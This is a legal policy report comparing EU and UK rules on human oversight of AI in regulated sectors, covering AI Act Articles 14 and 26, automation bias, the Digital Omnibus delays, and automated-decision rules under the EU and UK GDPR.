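# Human Oversight of AI in High-Risk and Regulated Sectors: The EU and UK Approaches Compared

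## What human oversight means and how the EU and UK regulate AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, interpret its output, and can disregard, override or stop it. It matters most when the output affects someone's job, credit, medical treatment or liberty. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, but this requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute and relies on data protection law and the regulators that already supervise finance, medicine and other sectors.

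### Three forms of oversight

In the strictest form of human oversight, a person approves every output before it takes effect. For example, a customer-service worker reads each reply an AI system drafts, then sends or rewrites it. Engineers often call this having a human in the loop. In a looser form, usually called a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as a driver does when a car holds its own lane and speed on a motorway. A person can also review the system's decisions afterwards, like someone who checks the spam folder once a week for messages the filter should have let through.

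Each form has a weakness. Approval beforehand can stop a mistake from reaching anyone, but it is slow, and a person who approves hundreds of outputs a day may start to agree out of habit. Researchers call this tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias. Someone watching the system has to notice a problem while there is still time to act. Later review suits only mistakes that somebody can undo. A lost email can be recovered from the spam folder, but a patient who went home with a missed tumour has lost months of treatment. Organisations can also combine the forms. A bank might let software grant small loans, send every refusal to a member of staff, and audit a sample of both each quarter.

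On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was talking about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, and the prospect that such models might soon improve themselves with little human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails for an international agreement. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Oversight law in high-risk and regulated sectors mostly deals with more ordinary situations, such as a loan officer, radiologist or police officer making a decision with a system's output on the screen.

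### How the AI Act is built

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and places strict requirements on high-risk systems. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026) lists requirements for risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, registration, record-keeping and incident reporting. Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight.

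Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. When a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider, and the employer who runs applications through the tool is the deployer. An employer who builds the tool in-house is both. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU (Article 2, in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A recruitment agency in Leeds that ranks candidates for a client in Lyon therefore has to take both the EU and UK regimes into account.

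A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Under the first, the AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, such as those on toys or medical devices, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Under the second, the system must be intended for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, whatever product it is part of. The law firm Cooley gives employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure as examples of these purposes.

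An AI system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act names four such cases, including systems that perform a narrow procedural task and systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, documents that judgement and registers the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a profiling tool used in recruitment remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Human control does count at an earlier stage, when the Commission considers adding a new use to Annex III. One of its criteria is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a decision that may lead to harm.

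Under the product route, the rules on oversight depend on which section of Annex I covers the product. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the sector's own law sets the detailed requirements. Cars, trains and aircraft were in Section B from the start, and machinery was moved there in 2026. Toys and medical devices remain in Section A, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. However, the Commission may limit individual requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including human oversight, if the sector's own law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. Until it does, makers of medical AI cannot be sure which law will govern human oversight of their products.

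National bodies, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, are mainly responsible for enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a narrower but growing role. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company or group developed, as well as systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Cooley notes that national authorities keep the lead in law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

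### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its high-risk stage was due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed it. This amending regulation took effect on 27 July, a few days before the high-risk stage was due to begin.

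| High-risk systems | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, systems that meet it are presumed to comply with the EU law it covers. Without these standards, Cooley explains, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance with no finished benchmark. The Commission had proposed that the rules could start earlier if standards and guidance were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, hoping for more clarity and predictability, Pinsent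 Masons reports.

Even in December 2027 the duties will not apply to every system in use. A system already on the market before its start date is covered only if someone substantially modifies it later. Cooley adds that this exemption applies by type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling identical ones. An employer could therefore buy a ranking tool in 2029 that is exempt from the oversight duties because the same model was on sale in 2027 and its design has not materially changed. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

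The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Under one of them, when police use live facial recognition in public places, nobody may make a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. The Omnibus also softened a duty already in force, which required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to Cooley, the new wording has the Commission and member states "support and facilitate" that effort, which leaves organisations with less to prove about staff training.

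### How the UK regulates AI

The British design dates from a white paper of March 2023, in which the Conservative government of the day gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Human oversight is not one of the named principles, but it fits most easily under accountability, since somebody has to answer for what a system does, and under contestability, since somebody has to hear a person's challenge to a decision. The principles have no statutory force. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, the government decided against a cross-sector law with a single AI regulator because it thought such a law would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly to new technology.

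The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the arrangement but changed its emphasis. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, the white paper envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, while Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan encouraged them to promote innovation. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, restated the policy in a written answer (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", under existing data protection, competition, equality and sector-specific rules.

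In practice, this spreads the work across many regulators. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 whose remit touches AI. The Information Commissioner's Office handles personal data. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency treats most AI with a medical purpose as a medical device. The Financial Conduct Authority has told firms that it will apply its existing rules to AI, including those that hold senior managers to account, rather than write special ones. To find out what it must require of its human reviewers, an organisation has to check its sector's rules and data protection law, which Parliament amended in 2025. Recruiters have no sector regulator, so only the general law applies to them.

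Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the result "patchy and confused". It found that no single body coordinates the regulators and that people harmed by AI can be left without any means of redress. The committee also objected that large developers are too free to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot a risk. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by giving providers duties of their own. The committee asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. In its reply of 20 November, as summarised in Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government stressed the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators.

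### Whether the UK will pass an AI law

As of early December 2026, the UK government has introduced no AI bill and has no timetable for one. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that opened the parliamentary session on 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plan for further AI regulation among them. RPC's *Part 1* records that a private member's bill to create an AI Authority, introduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, did not get past its first reading, the stage at which a bill formally enters Parliament.

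Ministers have sounded less sure of their position since the summer. In September a government spokesperson conceded that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A few weeks later Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat at Cabinet, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). In his evidence to the Liaison Committee, Burnham put international agreement first. National legislation would then follow common principles that the G20 group of large economies might adopt in November 2027.

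The nearest thing to new AI powers in the UK is a proposed clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government tabled it in October, and it would let the government inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to the idea. The bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November, is about the security of essential services, and Burnham accepted that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls for much more, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but its report is also mainly about frontier models. A law on those lines could still leave open what a British employer or hospital must require of the person who checks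 an AI system's output.

### Five questions for comparing the two regimes

The EU has a single statute and the UK has a collection of rules, so comparing titles and institutions reveals little about what an overseer has to do. It is more useful to ask the same questions about each rule, whatever kind of document it comes from.

1. **Who carries the duty?** The AI Act divides it between provider and deployer. Regulation at the point of use puts more of the weight on the organisation that runs the system.
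2. **What must the human be able to do?** The answer may be as little as understanding an output, or as much as reversing it or shutting the system down.
3. **When must the human be able to do it?** A rule may call for a person before the output takes effect, while the system runs, or only once somebody complains.
4. **What proof is required?** A regulator might accept a written procedure, or might want test results and logs that show how often reviewers changed the outcome.
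5. **What follows a failure?** Possible consequences include a fine, the withdrawal of a product, a claim in court by the person affected, and a penalty for a named executive.

Rules can agree on some of these questions and differ on others. Suppose two countries regulate a lender whose software assesses loan applications. Both place the duty on the lender and require a reviewer with the authority to reverse a refusal. In the first country, the reviewer must look at the case before the refusal goes out. In the second, the software may refuse immediately, and the applicant may then ask for a review. A summary would probably say that both countries require human review, which is right about who holds the duty and what authority the reviewer has. But in the second country, no human reviews the refusal if the applicant does not know about the right to ask or has no energy left to use it.

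Rules with identical wording can still differ on the last two questions. If one regulator asks lenders for a sample of reversed decisions every year and another asks for nothing until it receives a complaint, a lender under the first has a reason to give its reviewers time to disagree with the software, while a lender under the second can satisfy its regulator for years with a line in a policy document.

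## What the AI Act requires for human oversight

The AI Act splits human oversight duties between the provider, which builds a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 covers what the provider must build, and Article 26 covers whom the deployer must put in charge of oversight. The Digital Omnibus delayed both articles until at least December 2027 but left their main oversight duties unchanged.

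### What providers must build

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, as it stood in July 2026, begins with a general duty on providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The interface matters because it determines what the overseer sees. If a tool for ranking job applicants shows only a score out of 100, the recruiter has little to check the score against.

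Human oversight under Article 14(2) aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The provision puts most emphasis on risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot sell a tool trained on poor data and count on recruiters to correct it. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law who wrote a commentary on Article 14, similarly warns in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) that adding a human should not become an excuse to cut back other safeguards.

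Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The maker of the ranking tool might hide each score until the recruiter has recorded a view of the application. It might also instruct employers to have a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. In either case, the provider must identify the measures before the tool goes on sale.

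Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected results
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
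- (e) intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar

The first three items are about what the overseer knows, and the last two are about what the overseer has the power to do. The reference to a safe state matters much more for a system that controls a town's water supply than for a ranking tool, which anyone can switch off without danger. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, paragraph 5 also normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

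### What the wording leaves open

Apart from that rule on biometric matches, Article 14 does not specify when a person must look at a case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the roles people play in AI systems, argues that the Act's overseer is a "human on the loop", who supervises the system but need not take part in every decision. On this reading, Article 14 would let an employer's tool reject applicants automatically as long as somebody competent monitors the results and can reverse them, although data protection law may forbid it.

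The wording is also vague about how good the oversight has to be. The provider must make sure that overseers are "enabled" to do the five things on the list, but a recruiter can be able to override a ranking without ever doing so. Even this duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, no limit on how many systems one person may watch and no share of errors that overseers must catch. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal commentary In Principle, finds the Act clear about its aims but much less clear about the specific duties of the organisations involved.

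*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism, focusing on item (b). As far as they know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The legislative history barely explains why the drafters chose this one, although people can also make the opposite mistake and distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier worry more that overseers only have to "remain aware" of automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify and meet it with a paragraph in the manual, whether or not that changes how anyone works.

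They also argue that item (b) puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones, because it addresses the provider alone. In the research they review, automation bias depends partly on the design of the interface, which the provider controls, but also on tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The employer controls most of these other factors, for instance by setting how many applications a recruiter must get through in an afternoon.

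Enforcement is even harder because awareness is a state of mind. One bad decision will rarely prove automation bias, since psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias. Rerunning a workplace's review process as an experiment would also be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told about automation bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

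An expert would also need to know what the right decision was, and an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues shows how difficult that can be. The provider of a recruitment tool says the tool will select applicants from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, giving a ratio of 75%, which is below the provider's threshold. The employer may still consider the result fair, because selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A court would apply EU discrimination law, which does not depend on the provider's figure. If the provider, the employer and the court can disagree about which result is fair, it is hard to show that trust in the machine led the recruiter away from the fair one.

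### How far the word "effectively" answers the critics

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than make awareness possible, even though the wording they criticise implies that this is enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they think this requirement means nothing if nobody checks whether the measures worked. The article's structure supports them, because paragraph 4, which contains the weak word "enabled", exists to implement paragraph 1, which contains the strong word "effectively". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* similarly concludes that someone who monitors a system properly may protect people better than someone who approves every decision without much thought.

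Vague wording also has some merit. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias and how to reduce it, so a detailed rule could have written the wrong remedy into law. Remedies can also overcorrect. For example, constantly prompting recruiters to doubt a tool's rankings may lead them to reject good ones, harming both the employer and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias and other biases, so that the expected measures can change with the evidence.

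If the law requires oversight to be effective, someone has to measure its effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies. A checklist can confirm that the ranking tool has an override button. To find out whether recruiters use the button when they should, the provider would need a test such as planting known errors in the rankings and counting how many the recruiters catch. The Act does not specify which method to use, so providers will probably prefer the cheaper one.

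The same word may have larger consequences for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that Article 14 could oblige providers to design agents for oversight that begins before the agent acts. The argument depends on the paper's stated assumption that reacting to an agent's behaviour is not effective enough by itself.

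### What deployers must do

According to Fink's commentary, effective oversight depends on the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The provider can help with the first two, but the environment is largely up to the deployer. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

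Article 26 does not define these terms. For the ranking tool, authority would presumably mean that a recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist without a manager's permission, and support would include enough time to read the application. According to Leiden University, Fink describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them, and says this sets them up for failure. A deployer whose staff were in that position would struggle to show that it had given them the necessary support. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so staffing and workload remain their choice.

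Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must also address automation bias, as far as they control its causes. Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, but they reason that its competence and training requirements should be read together with Article 14. If courts agree, much of the mismatch between provider and deployer would disappear. An employer that overloads its recruiters could then be in breach even if the software is well designed.

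Several other duties in Article 26 affect what overseers can do and what evidence they leave behind:

- Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using it.
- They must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, where they control them, for at least six months. An expert looking for time stamps would probably start with these logs, and an applicant who complains after seven months may find that they no longer exist.
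- Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work.
- Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help to make decisions about people must tell those people that they are using the system.

Under Article 86 of the Act, a person harmed by such a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Any right to have a human decide the case again comes from data protection law, not from either article.

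Staff training is the only area where the Omnibus changed the substance of a duty. The softened AI literacy duty in Article 4, as published by Osborne Clarke, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Because "no specific outcome is required" (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), an employer could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some recruiters learn little from it.

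The change should matter less than it first appears for people who oversee high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires them to have the necessary competence and training. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the Omnibus did not change this requirement. However, this stricter duty does not apply until December 2027, while the softer one applies now.

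### Penalties for breach

A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger companies (small mid-caps), the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. The article on fines, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lists Articles 16 and 26 but not Article 14. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the high-risk requirements.

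The authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was negligent and what the organisation had done to prevent it. An employer with records of training and of overturned rankings could therefore cite them in its defence. The AI literacy duty is not among the provisions that carry these fines, although member states must set penalties of some kind for any infringement of the Act.

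Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined. In a country that exempts them, a welfare office could put an untrained official in charge of a high-risk system without risking a fine. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to the market surveillance authority.

### Why a human in the loop does not change the risk class

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which gives providers a reason to avoid that classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, state that a provider cannot do so simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. Classification under Annex III depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and having a person make the final decision does not change that purpose. Human oversight is a requirement that follows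 from being classified as high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, and whether a system qualifies depends on the task it performs. The Commission wants providers to interpret the article's four conditions narrowly, and its examples show that a system can do little before it loses the exemption.

| Condition | May be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring documents or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
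| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for an official to review | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

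Human involvement can help to show that a system meets one of these conditions, and the condition on past decisions requires it. The system may influence a completed assessment only after "proper human review". The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review, in which the official weighs the system's result together with everything that went into the original assessment. The system must also flag the discrepancy and give information about it. Providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into small exempt parts, because the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system, including linked AI agents.

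Laux and Ruschemeier had criticised the exemption a year before the draft appeared. Automation bias can lead people to follow a system meant only to support them. Yet no authority checks the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale. Once a system is exempt, Article 14 no longer applies, so it does not require the provider to make the reviewer aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before they claim the exemption.

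The draft guidelines partly address this criticism, since a system intended to recommend an outcome in a specific case no longer counts as preparatory, even if the official is free to disagree. But the test still depends on the provider's intended use, and officials may use a tool differently. If a search tool regularly misses a rule that would help claimants, an official who trusts it will miss the rule too, and the tool could still be exempt.

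The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing them. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December.

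Even the final version of these guidelines will contain little on how to oversee a system, because they only cover classification. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission said that further guidelines would cover the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, but those guidelines were still unpublished in May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest, including the one on oversight, were still in development.

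### What the UK has instead

UK law places no general duty on developers to design AI systems for human oversight. A company that sells a ranking tool only to British employers faces no equivalent of Article 14. Sector rules fill part of the gap, most clearly in medicine.

The UK has no general counterpart to Article 26 either. In finance, the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for their area of the firm, including its use of AI, but that is different from requiring the person overseeing the AI to be trained and to have the authority to disagree with it. The UK also has no general AI literacy duty and no specific fine for poor oversight of AI, so any penalty has to come from data protection law, equality law or sector rules.

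UK data protection law applies safeguards to individual decisions rather than to a class of high-risk systems. If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and is made without meaningful human involvement, it counts as solely automated and the person gets extra safeguards. Human involvement can therefore change which safeguards apply, whereas under the AI Act a ranking tool stays high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. EU data protection law also distinguishes solely automated decisions from others, so this contrast reflects the type of law as much as the country.

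A British employer that wants explanations its recruiters can understand and an override that works has to ask for them in the contract when it buys the tool. A French employer can expect both by law if the tool is high-risk and covered by the new rules.

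## Automated decisions under EU and UK data protection law

Data protection law already covers many of the decisions that the AI Act's oversight duties will cover from December 2027. The EU and UK rules on solely automated decisions were almost identical until 5 February 2026. EU law still prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK now allows most of them if the organisation provides safeguards.

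### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. In 1995, an EU directive extended the principle to other decisions.

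Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Since the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the decision does not have to come from the organisation that deals with the person.

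Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision still counts as "solely" automated under Article 22 if a human gives it only a token review, such as a single click. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company that takes a forbidden decision breaks the law even if the person affected never complains.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. A company may use special category data, such as health or ethnicity, in these decisions only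 with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

The legal effect of human involvement therefore depends on when it happens. If a person takes a real part before the decision is made, Article 22 does not apply. A later review at the request of the person affected is a safeguard, and does not take the decision outside Article 22. A recruiter who reads an application only after the rejected applicant complains has not taken part in the rejection, so the employer still needs to rely on an exception.

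### What the UK changed in February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A turns the point about token reviews into a statutory test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

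The bigger change is that a UK organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions if it uses only ordinary personal data. It needs a lawful basis, as for any other use of the data, and must provide safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington).

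Two restrictions remain on solely automated significant decisions. First, if an employer's software takes applicants' health into account, the employer must either have their explicit consent or show a substantial public interest and that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the law requires or authorises it. Second, no organisation may base such a decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", a new lawful basis that covers a list of pre-approved public interest purposes. For these purposes, organisations do not have to weigh their own needs against the individual's rights.

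For every solely automated significant decision based on personal data, Article 22C requires measures that:

- give the person information about the decision
- enable the person to make representations about it
- enable the person to obtain human intervention
- enable the person to contest it

The last three UK safeguards closely match the EU's minimum safeguards. The EU list does not include a duty to provide information because other articles of the GDPR already require companies to disclose automated decisions and explain their logic. The UK kept those general duties. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that, under the ICO's draft guidance, the new UK duty requires an explanation of the outcome in the particular case, and repeating the privacy notice would not be enough.

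Once the decision is made, a rejected job applicant in Leeds therefore has at least as many rights on paper as one in Lyon. EU and UK law differ on whether the employer may let software alone make that decision.

| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Ordinary personal data | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Any lawful basis except recognised legitimate interest |
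| Special category data | One of the exceptions, plus explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest plus a contract or legal authority |
| Safeguards after the decision | Human intervention, a chance to give a point of view, and a right to contest | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
| Source of the test for human involvement | Guidelines and court rulings | Statute, which ministers can supplement |

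Under Article 22D of the UK GDPR, the Secretary of State may make regulations declaring that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A minister could use this power to rule out hurried reviews, or to declare that a brief check is enough for some kinds of decision. People affected by decisions that received only a brief check would then lose the safeguards. Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives the Commission no such power.

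The Act also contains different tests for the police and the intelligence services. In law enforcement, the safeguards cover only decisions with an adverse effect. A police force can withhold them where necessary, for instance to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an intelligence officer always had that opportunity but never used it, although the same behaviour by a recruiter would not satisfy the ordinary test for human involvement.

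### The Commission's proposal to amend Article 22

The EU may move some way towards the UK position. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. The European Parliament tracks the proposal's progress in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

The Commission's proposal would have replaced a person's right under Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It would also have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

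The clarification about contracts would probably have had more practical effect than the new opening words. On a strict reading of the current law, an employer that could hire people to read applications cannot easily argue that it needs software to reject them. Under the Commission's wording, the employer could make that argument even if people were available to read the applications.

Member states have resisted at least part of this. An early compromise text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May, appears to restore the right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble keeps the point that, for contracts, a company may automate a decision that a human could have taken.

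On 21 October, the member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers personal data, AI training and cookies but mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. Rijo (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, and Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) expects it to settle its position in February. The existing Article 22 will therefore remain in force well into 2027 at least.

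Even the Commission's original version would only have narrowed the gap between EU and UK law, because it kept the closed list of three grounds, which the UK has abolished for ordinary personal data. A French employer would have found it easier to rely on a contract, but would still have needed one of the three grounds.

### How regulators define real human involvement

Both regimes still depend on whether, as a matter of fact, a human took a real part in the decision. The most detailed British answer is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published in draft on 31 March. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gave a longer answer a year earlier in its consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

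Neither document is binding. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May and still listed the guidance as a draft in June. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Slaughter and May expected this year. For its paper, the AP drew on the EU guidelines, academic research, court decisions and its staff's experience, and discussed the text with other European authorities. It planned to revise the paper later in 2025.

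The ICO gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

A human should apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designer finishes work before the system assesses anyone. Entering the data does not count either. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

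The AP agrees on most of this. The reviewer, whom it calls the assessor, must be competent, understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results and be allowed to overrule it. The AP adds that the less time an assessor has, the less meaningful the intervention becomes. It sets no minimum, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it asks organisations how many cases each assessor handles a day and whether there is a target. The ICO's five criteria do not cover time or workload, though a reviewer who has no time to read the file would presumably fail the criterion on considering the relevant data.

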